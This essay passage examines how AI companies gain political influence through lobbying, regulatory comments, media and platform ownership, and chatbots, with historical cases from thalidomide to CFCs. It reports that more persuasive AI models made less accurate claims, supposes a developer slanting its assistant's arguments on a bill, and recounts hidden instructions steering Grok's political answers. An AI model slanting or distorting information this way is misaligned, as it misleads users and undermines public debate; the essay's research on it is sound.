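The filings list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on and the parts of government it contacted, but not which officials it met or how much it spent on each bill. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they also don't show whether the company supported or opposed a provision, or whether policy changed as a result.

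Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls as a lobbying issue in the third quarter. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued publicly against tight limits on sales to China, while Anthropic has argued for them. Adding their budgets together as "industry lobbying on export controls" would therefore combine money from opposite sides. Each company also has a commercial reason for its position, though either could still be right about national security. Nvidia wants customers, and Anthropic would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

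POGO reports that companies' positions on regulation vary and that some favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action shows that this is too strong. A company can still support regulation in general while lobbying to weaken the clause that would cost it most.

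A lot of influence never appears in the filings. An employee who spends less than a fifth of her time lobbying generally doesn't have to register. Federal reports also cover little of the lobbying companies do in state capitals, and companies don't have to report grants to universities or think tanks as lobbying.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts about these wider routes for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten described "academic capture", in which companies influence researchers, for example through funding. Nine described control over the information officials receive. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven thought officials deferred to AI companies because of the companies' prestige.

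These numbers count the experts who mentioned each route and don't measure how well it works. Seventeen people can't represent everyone who makes AI policy, and the kinds of influence they mentioned often may just be easier to see. But the interviews suggest that a company could spend nothing on registered lobbyists and still help decide what a bill is about. An official who hears mostly about a rogue model might write the inspection bill around that danger and leave out biased hiring software, even if no lobbyist asked for that.

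The experts worried mainly about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals. Stigler, by contrast, expected industries to ask for rules that keep competitors out.

### Comments on draft rules

After Congress passes a law, a federal agency often has to fill in the details. It publishes a draft rule, invites comments from anyone and must consider them before issuing the final version. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes AI oversight as increasingly moving through procedures like this rather than one sweeping federal rule. If so, the comment stage could matter as much as the votes in Congress.

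In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how the final rules differed from the drafts. Business comments had an important influence on the final rules, and other comments did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

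An agency may have planned a change before businesses asked for it, so this comparison can't prove influence as firmly as an experiment could. Agencies can also respond to a comment without conceding anything. In a newer study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports his explanation that agencies discuss comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect themselves in court.

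Tran and colleagues then asked who supplies regulators with evidence about AI. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass-mailed copies. They used AI models to extract and help classify each comment's sources, and checked samples by hand. Among comments of the same length, those from civil society groups, universities, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

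Businesses weren't reliably more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, either. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues see little support here for the idea that industry uses public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but a developer's biggest advantage is knowing things that nobody has published. It can tell an agency what an inspection would cost, or how a model behaved in an internal test, without citing anything. The count could also undervalue some of the sources businesses cited, because a technical report on a company's website might fall into the same category as a blog post. The study didn't measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind, partly because many of the 40 dockets haven't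 produced a regulation.

Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two are dividing the work, with firms describing their experience and associations making the legal case. Counting them separately may make the industry look less prepared than it is.

### Officials who need the developer's knowledge

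Regulators can't avoid talking to AI companies. If nobody at the agency has trained a large model, someone has to explain which tests would reveal a dangerous model and which a developer could easily pass by training for them. A rule written without this knowledge could be expensive and protect nobody. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

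Officials can learn useful things even from a biased expert with money at stake. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that how much an expert can credibly reveal depends on how far the expert's interests differ from the listener's.

Suppose the right length for an inspection is 30 days for a simple model and 90 days for a risky one. Only the developer knows which kind it has, and it always wants an inspection 15 days shorter than the right one, so it wants 75 days for a risky model. It would get 90 days if it told the truth about that model and 30 if it lied. The developer prefers 90 because 30 is much further from what it wants, perhaps because a short inspection would miss a serious flaw that would ruin its business. It therefore tells the truth, and officials can believe it.

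Now suppose the developer wants each inspection to be 40 days shorter than it should be. For a risky model, it wants 50 days. Telling the truth gets it 90 days, which is 40 too many, while calling the model simple gets it 30, which is only 20 too few. The developer will therefore call every model simple, and officials will learn nothing from asking. In this example, the developer does better by telling the truth as long as it wants inspections shortened by less than 30 days, half the gap between the two inspection lengths.

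Officials can trust what developers tell them more on some questions than on others. A developer has little reason to mislead officials about how to protect its model from theft, because it wants to prevent theft too. It has much more reason to exaggerate what an inspection would cost. When companies disagree, officials can check one company's claims against another's, though this won't help if all the companies want the same thing. Officials could also ask their own experts, if the government pays for them.

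In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, partly because lawmakers can't gather the knowledge they need and the most organised groups influence the result. He would rather rely on general law, such as the law on fraud or negligence, which courts can apply to AI without a new statute.

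He may be right that a hurried law would suit the largest developers, but his solution deals with only one kind of influence. A legislature that followed his advice would give a company lobbying against any AI law what it wanted. General law also mostly applies after someone has been hurt, which is a serious limitation if the inspection bill is meant to prevent rare but very large harms.

### What a developer might ask for

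Whether lobbying harms the public depends on what the lobbyist wants. A developer could ask Congress to remove the penalties from the inspection bill, so that a company could fail an inspection and still release its model. This would weaken the rule for everyone, and the public would gain only if the penalties did more harm than good.

The developer could instead support strict inspections with a fixed fee of $5 million. It would hardly notice the fee, but a start-up with $10 million might have to close or sell itself. A fee that rose with revenue could fund the same inspections without keeping out rivals, so asking whether the developer would accept that change could help judge its motives.

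The company could also ask for a rule that helps both itself and the public, such as one requiring inspectors to report security flaws privately before publishing them. The company avoids embarrassment, and criminals don't learn about a flaw before someone fixes it.

Companies lobby for government support as well as for rules. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, says in the PYMNTS report that the current campaign aims as much to secure an industrial policy that supports AI companies as to deter regulation. This support includes defence contracts. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026) reports that dozens of AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. A contract can serve the public if the product works, but it can also make the government more dependent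 on the company it is supposed to regulate.

It can be hard to tell from its subject alone whether a lobbying request would benefit the public. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protections that would cover information sharing between competitors. Protection limited to warnings about dangerous model behaviour and security flaws would let developers alert each other quickly without fear of a lawsuit. If it also covered prices or release dates, companies could use it to compete less.

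## What does control of media and online platforms change?

A lobbyist has to ask an official for something, but the owner of a news channel can influence the official without meeting her. The channel's hosts might persuade viewers that the inspection bill is a bad idea. Its editors might not report on the bill, so that the 70% who favour it never learn that it failed. Or the senator in charge of the bill might drop it because she expects a week of hostile coverage, even though no viewer has changed his mind.

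Researchers know most about persuasion, because they can compare what people watched with how they voted. Omissions and threats leave fewer traces.

### Fox News and the Republican vote

*The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, compares voting in 9,256 American towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had become available than in towns where it hadn't. The study compares towns because conservatives tend to choose conservative channels, so Fox viewers would vote Republican more often than other people even if Fox persuaded nobody. Cable companies added the channel in about 20% of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000, and their choice of towns seemed to have little to do with local politics once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

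The abstract, which the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reproduces, estimates that Fox convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. The same number of new Republican votes is a much larger share of the regular audience than of everyone who ever tuned in.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns in the comparison group actually had Fox News on cable in 2000, and gives an updated range of 0.26 to 0.36 points. That is small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes that year.

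By 2008 almost every town had Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu used another source of chance variation, the channel's position in the local cable lineup. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and Fox's position depended largely on when each system had upgraded its equipment and which other new channels it was adding. The position didn't predict how Republican an area had been before Fox existed. It also didn't predict how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox, as expected, since they saw a different channel list. A typical difference in position led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, which raised the Republican vote among the people affected by 0.3 points.

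Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened without Fox on cable. The Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its slant became more conservative. The last figure would make Fox far more powerful than any campaign advertising, but it is the least certain, because the model has to extrapolate from the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to the removal of the whole channel. They estimated that MSNBC, Fox's liberal rival, had about zero effect, but that estimate was imprecise.

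Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) reported similar effects in *From viewers to voters*. They concluded that from 2000 to 2020, Fox News moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right and helped Republican candidates at several levels of government.

None of this shows that an owner decides the slant, because a channel might be giving its audience what it wants. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant than it had, which suggests that somebody at the channel was willing to give up viewers for the message. But they also cite Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that the owner's party made little difference to the slant of American newspapers. There are too few cable news channels to run the same test on them.

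### Television without news

An owner can also gain politically from non-political programmes. Silvio Berlusconi built a private television network in Italy in the early 1980s, later called Mediaset, and first ran for office in 1994. In 1985 only about half the population got a good signal from the network. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared similar towns that received a stronger or weaker signal because of hills and other accidents of geography. Berlusconi's party did about one percentage point better in 1994 in the towns that had the network early, and the advantage lasted for five elections.

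Mediaset carried light entertainment and films in those years and had no newscasts until 1991, so its early influence on viewers can't have come from biased news. The effect was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or over 54 when they first received the channels. Those who had watched as children did worse on reading and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. Berlusconi's party was especially popular with less educated and less engaged voters. The older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi.

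Berlusconi is very unlikely to have planned this, since by his own account he had no intention of entering politics until 1992 or 1993. When the effect on his party disappeared in 2013, another populist party, the Five Star Movement, did better in the same towns. The comparison measures only the effect of a few extra years of viewing, so it leaves out any effect Mediaset had once it reached everyone.

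### Leaving things out

In a September 2020 experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. The viewers watched nearly six hours a week on average, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. CNN was covering Covid and the integrity of the election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests.

The experiment had large effects on what these viewers knew and believed about current events. They also became more critical of Donald Trump and other Republicans but did not turn into typical CNN viewers. Broockman described them as still liking Trump while thinking he might have handled the pandemic better. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* reports the researchers' explanation, "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network selects the facts that help its side. Even fair-minded viewers can't hold a failure against anyone if they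 never hear about it.

Few of these viewers would have watched CNN for a month without being paid. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media have power partly because their audiences don't want to watch anything else. So although the experiment shows what viewers were missing, a rival channel couldn't easily reproduce its effect.

Local television gives better evidence of how owners affect coverage. The Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large conservative-leaning chain, bought 14 American stations in September 2017, ten of which had their own newscasts. Researchers compared transcripts from these stations with those from competitors in the same markets, before and after the sale. At the stations Sinclair bought, the share of coverage about national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of its usual level, mostly by replacing coverage of local politics. Their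 language about national politics also moved to the right, by about one standard deviation, measured across all stations.

Viewers didn't ask for Sinclair's changes to news coverage. Its stations gained no audience from them, and those it had owned for longer had ratings about one point below their competitors'. But Sinclair can make a national segment once and show it on all its stations, so it had a financial reason for the changes as well as a political one. Later research on nearly all local newscasts found that other chains changed local coverage in different directions, so the result depends on who the owner is as well as how many stations it has.

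The loss of local news coverage matters for AI governance because some decisions about AI are local. The voters who restricted data centres in 2026 first had to know that somebody planned to build one.

Leaving a story out of the news can have a larger effect than arguing about it. Suppose 70% of voters favour the inspection bill and 30% hear that their senator voted against it. If supporters and opponents of the bill are equally likely to hear about the vote, 21% of the electorate disagrees with her vote and knows about it. If the news barely mentions the vote and only 5% hear of it, that group shrinks to 3.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. To get the same result by persuasion while 30% still heard about the vote, the bill's opponents would have to reduce support among those people from 70% to about 12%. No experiment or election study has found a media effect close to that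 size.

But one outlet usually can't keep a story quiet while others report it. The owner of one channel out of ten might reduce the share of people who hear of the vote from 30% to 27%. Owners have more power to keep a story quiet when people use few outlets and those outlets have the same reason to ignore it. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could influence elections substantially more if the channels had fewer owners.

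### What a government paid for silence

Bribery records from Peru in the 1990s give an unusual measure of how much politicians can value media coverage. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and broadcasters, and kept signed receipts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare how much he paid each group.

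| Who took the money | Typical payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges (a rough guess) |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million for the three largest payments | Over $3 million |

For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. It also promised to broadcast nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval. Tabloids had set prices, including $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

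McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid the most to remove it. That inference is reasonable, but the size of a bribe also depends on how much the recipient can demand. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so he could refuse a politician who asked for too much and approach another. He needed almost every large channel, because a single one reporting freely could inform the whole country, so each owner could hold out for more. The low bribes paid to judges therefore don't prove that courts hardly mattered.

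Later events support their conclusion better than the prices do. Montesinos had not bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 it showed a tape of him paying an opposition politician to change sides. Other stations soon showed more tapes, and the government fell.

In Peru the government controlled the media, but media owners can also influence governments. If coverage is worth that much to politicians, an owner can expect cash or other favors in return for it. In October 1984, Italian judges ordered Berlusconi's transmitters confiscated because his network broke the rules against national private broadcasting. Bettino Craxi, the prime minister and Berlusconi's political sponsor, issued an emergency decree that let the network keep operating. Durante and colleagues add that Berlusconi later entered politics partly because he feared that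 a left-wing government would reform the media industry.

### Politicians who expect to be on the news

Fear of coverage is harder to measure in a democracy with many outlets. Pacific Standard's *The Fox News Effect* describes research finding that members of Congress with Fox News in their districts acted as though they expected more Republicans to vote. Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues wrote a book on how the channel's spread affected House candidates. The political scientist Markus Prior concluded from their book that, ironically, Fox may sometimes affect politics because lawmakers believe it does.

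When fear of coverage changes what politicians do, it leaves little evidence, and no survey of viewers would detect it. The same is true of the super PAC threats that Chamon and Kaplan modelled, which also leave little evidence when they succeed. In a passage that Truth or Fiction quotes, Broockman and Kalla acknowledged that their experiment was not well placed to measure effects on elites or on what other media cover. Coverage could therefore have large effects on politicians even if its effects on viewers are small.

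### Who decides what appears in a feed?

An online platform can change what millions of people see by adjusting the algorithm that selects and orders the posts in their feeds. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' usual feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts from accounts the user follows. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

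Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test whether feeds matter politically, which would weaken the conclusion that they don't matter much. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's cooperation. Because 24% of the users had started on the chronological feed, they could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

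As on Facebook, switching the algorithm off did not change political attitudes, but switching it on did. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, but their party loyalties did not change.

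This is probably because the algorithm affected whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Users who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those accounts after switching back. People in the Facebook experiment had used an algorithmic feed for years, so turning it off might not have undone its effects.

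The results for switching on the algorithmic feed come from only about 1,200 people, and the margins of error are wide. The 4.7-point effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly.

Neither experiment shows how much power an owner has. Both changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. An owner who changed the whole platform would also affect which posts journalists noticed and what politicians thought voters cared about. The tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found may not have been Elon Musk's choice. He had bought the platform the year before, but earlier researchers had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. An algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people reading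 could favour one side without anyone intending it.

Another team used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds, and this changed how the users felt about the other party. The team worked from outside the platform, but X's owner could make the same change to every user's feed at once.

### Chatbots as persuaders

Unlike a broadcaster, a chatbot can respond to a particular person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Further training after a model's initial training raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than using personal data or a larger model. The same methods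 made the models' claims less accurate.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The debaters shifted participants' ratings by 8.3 points on average. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 to 6 points more, depending on which AI conversations the researchers used for the comparison.

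The models' advantage came mostly from volume. They wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

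AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

### From the laboratory to an election

The 13-point rise in average agreement with one policy doesn't mean that 13% of people will change their vote, because voters choose between parties they already know and weigh many issues at once. Participants were also paid to focus on a single persuader for 14 minutes. In a campaign, most people would close the window, and the rest would also hear from the other side.

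The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Suppose one voter in ten has such a conversation about the inspection bill. If the effects were as large as in the experiment, average support across the electorate would be about 1.3 points higher on the 100-point scale right afterwards, but only 0.19 points higher several months later. A campaign that reached people just before a referendum could still matter, and so could an assistant that people consulted every week. But no one has measured what hundreds of such conversations would do, and each one might have less effect as people heard the same arguments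 again.

Access to voters may therefore matter more than skill in persuading them. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, whereas the developer of a popular assistant already has users who ask it questions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had access to the same models. A developer that opposed the inspection bill could let its assistant give a long case against inspections and a short, dull case for them.

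### Changing the instructions

An AI assistant can influence people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The effect might be smaller on abortion or gun control, because social media's value is a vague question on which many people have mixed feelings. AI inspections are probably more like social media in this respect.

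Developer instructions have changed the political answers given by Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI develops and offers on X. In February 2025, users found hidden instructions for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for adding them without approval, and the company removed them. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

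These incidents show how little effort this kind of control takes, though they don't show that Musk ordered anything or that any user's opinion changed. A newspaper owner who wants a new editorial line has to find editors willing to follow it, and some may resign or talk to a rival, while a few sentences of instructions can change a chatbot's answers for all its users within minutes. Users noticed both changes because they were crude. They would be much less likely to notice if an assistant left one good argument out of its answers about inspections.

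### Owners with a stake in AI

Several of the largest platforms belong to companies that also build AI models. Musk controls X and Grok. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares with extra votes. Google owns YouTube, the Gemini assistant and the most widely used search engine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have backed opposite sides in the fight over AI regulation, OpenAI through its president and Anthropic directly.

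Some owners of older media have a financial interest in AI too. Jeff Bezos, who bought the *Washington Post* in 2013, founded Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In August 2025 a company run by David Ellison took over Paramount, the parent of CBS News. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI. Oracle also took a 15% stake in the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026.

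Bezos has used this position openly. In October 2024 he decided that the *Post* would drop a planned endorsement of Kamala Harris, and in February 2025 he announced that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications. About 250,000 readers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions after the first decision, so it cost the paper money. But readers can replace a newspaper more easily than they can leave a platform that all their friends use.

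Ownership alone doesn't show that any of these people have slanted coverage of AI laws. They also compete with each other, and Musk has good reason to let X users hear about a safety failure at OpenAI. But the owners would have less reason to draw attention to an inspection bill that would be expensive for all of them.

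## When have democracies overruled the industry behind a technology?

Drug companies, petrol companies, cigarette makers and chemical manufacturers all had money, lobbyists and knowledge that outsiders lacked, but governments still imposed rules that each industry had fought. This took about three years in one case and fifty in another.

### Drugs after thalidomide

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but generally not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices in 1959, and a former executive told him that some products on sale did nothing. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill to tighten testing and lower prices. John Swann, a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the industry, the American Medical Association and many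 medical researchers opposed the bill. The White House didn't support it at first either.

The William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries. Its application would have taken effect automatically if the FDA had not acted within 60 days, but the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, sent it back as incomplete. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia traced an outbreak of severe limb defects to thalidomide. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States.

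This near miss got little attention until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff gave Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. Bringing in the crowd when you are losing is the tactic Schattschneider described. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. But they largely won on prices, which Kefauver had originally aimed to lower. Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

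Delay did Americans little harm in this case because Kelsey already had the power to block the drug. About ten of the 17 American cases came from supposed trials, in which doctors gave the drug to some 20,000 people. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) describes these trials as closer to marketing than to research. Earlier controls on trials might have prevented some of those cases.

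It's less clear that the law was good for the public overall. About 42 new chemical compounds a year reached the American market before the law, and 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the law for markedly reducing innovation and estimated that its net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drugs. Edgar and Rothman call such claims hotly contested, but agree that FDA staff had a strong incentive to be too cautious, because nobody rewarded them for approving a good drug. A Cato Institute article (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believed the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

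### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors engineers found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. According to a timeline in The Nation, the US Public Health Service warned about leaded fuel in 1922, a year before it went on sale, and workers at a plant making the additive were dying by 1923. Critics such as the physician Alice Hamilton said alcohol or benzene would also prevent knocking, as Kovarik notes in *Ethyl leaded gasoline and alternatives*. Several cities and states banned the fuel for a time, but in 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for prohibiting it. For the next four decades, much of the research on lead and health came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist the industry had hired.

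The geochemist Clair Patterson broke this near-monopoly by accident. Lead from petrol kept contaminating his samples, and in 1965 he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", as The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* recounts. The industry also split. GM and Standard Oil had sold their additive company, Ethyl, in 1962, according to Type Investigations (2000). After Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, agreed to fit new cars with catalytic converters. Leaded petrol ruins these converters, so GM now needed unleaded petrol.

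In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to cut lead in petrol. Ethyl sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. The United States finished banning leaded petrol for cars in 1996. ZME Science (2022) reports that Algeria, the last country to use it, stopped in 2021.

In the companies' defence, until 1979 there was no convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduced children's IQ, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. But the industry paid for most of the research, so it was partly responsible for the lack of evidence.

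McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The loss was greatest, averaging 5.9 points, among people born between 1966 and 1970, more than forty years after the first warnings. The estimate includes lead from paint and pipes, and the researchers inferred children's blood lead levels before 1976 from petrol sales. But petrol was the main source for most of the period, so much of the loss was probably avoidable.

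### Tobacco

Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Cigarette companies responded in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement that denied there was proof and promised to fund research. They kept disputing the link for decades, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had knowingly deceived the public.

In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the next year, but the same law stopped states from requiring stronger ones. After that, much of the progress came from outside Congress. States raised cigarette taxes and sued tobacco companies, which agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. *Stuck in Neutral* counts 26 states that adopted comprehensive smoke-free laws between 2000 and 2014. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in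 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled that it lacked the authority, and Congress didn't grant it until 2009. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 law, while rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead.

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to 16.8% in 2014, according to *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact*. *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths* (Holford, Meza and colleagues, 2014) estimated that tobacco control, including education campaigns and lawsuits as well as laws, prevented 8 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012. Smoking still killed 17.7 million people in the same period, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antismoking crusade has saved 8 million lives in 50 years, study says*.

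Tobacco control prevented only 11% of expected early deaths in its first decade, but 48% between 2004 and 2012. If it had prevented 48% throughout, about 4.3 million more people would have avoided an early death. Faster laws couldn't have saved all of them, because former smokers remain at higher risk for years, but the figure gives some idea of the harm done by slow progress.

### The ozone layer

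In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed harm. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when cheap alternatives existed. Producers then organised against further limits, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes when new rules looked unlikely.

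British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont backed international limits. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit from substitutes, which would be hard to sell while CFCs remained cheap. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out by 1996 and provided money to help poorer countries comply.

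In 2020 the EPA estimated that the treaty would prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That may be too high, since people might have covered up if the sun had become more dangerous. Delay did harm here too, because CFCs remain in the air for 50 years or more, and some of those released while governments argued are still there. A United Nations scientific panel expects the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

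### Privacy law, where concern has not been enough

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. Several scandals had come before the survey. In 2018 people learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and in 2021 former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released the company's internal research on harm to teenagers. But a broad privacy bill that passed a House committee 53–2 in 2022 never reached the House floor, and a children's online safety bill that passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 did not pass the House.

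Lobbying was only part of the reason. Californian politicians objected that the privacy bill would preempt their state's stronger law. California's legislature had passed that law in 2018 so that Alastair Mactaggart, a rich property developer, would withdraw a measure he had paid to put on the ballot. About 20 states had general privacy laws by 2025, some of them much more favorable to the industry. Reuters reported that Virginia's began with a draft from an Amazon lobbyist.

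The European Union has had a stricter privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018, so democracies can regulate this industry. But Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones.

### Nuclear power, where the public may have been wrong

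In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Austria later built a coal plant nearby. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close its reactors sooner than planned, and it shut the last three in 2023.

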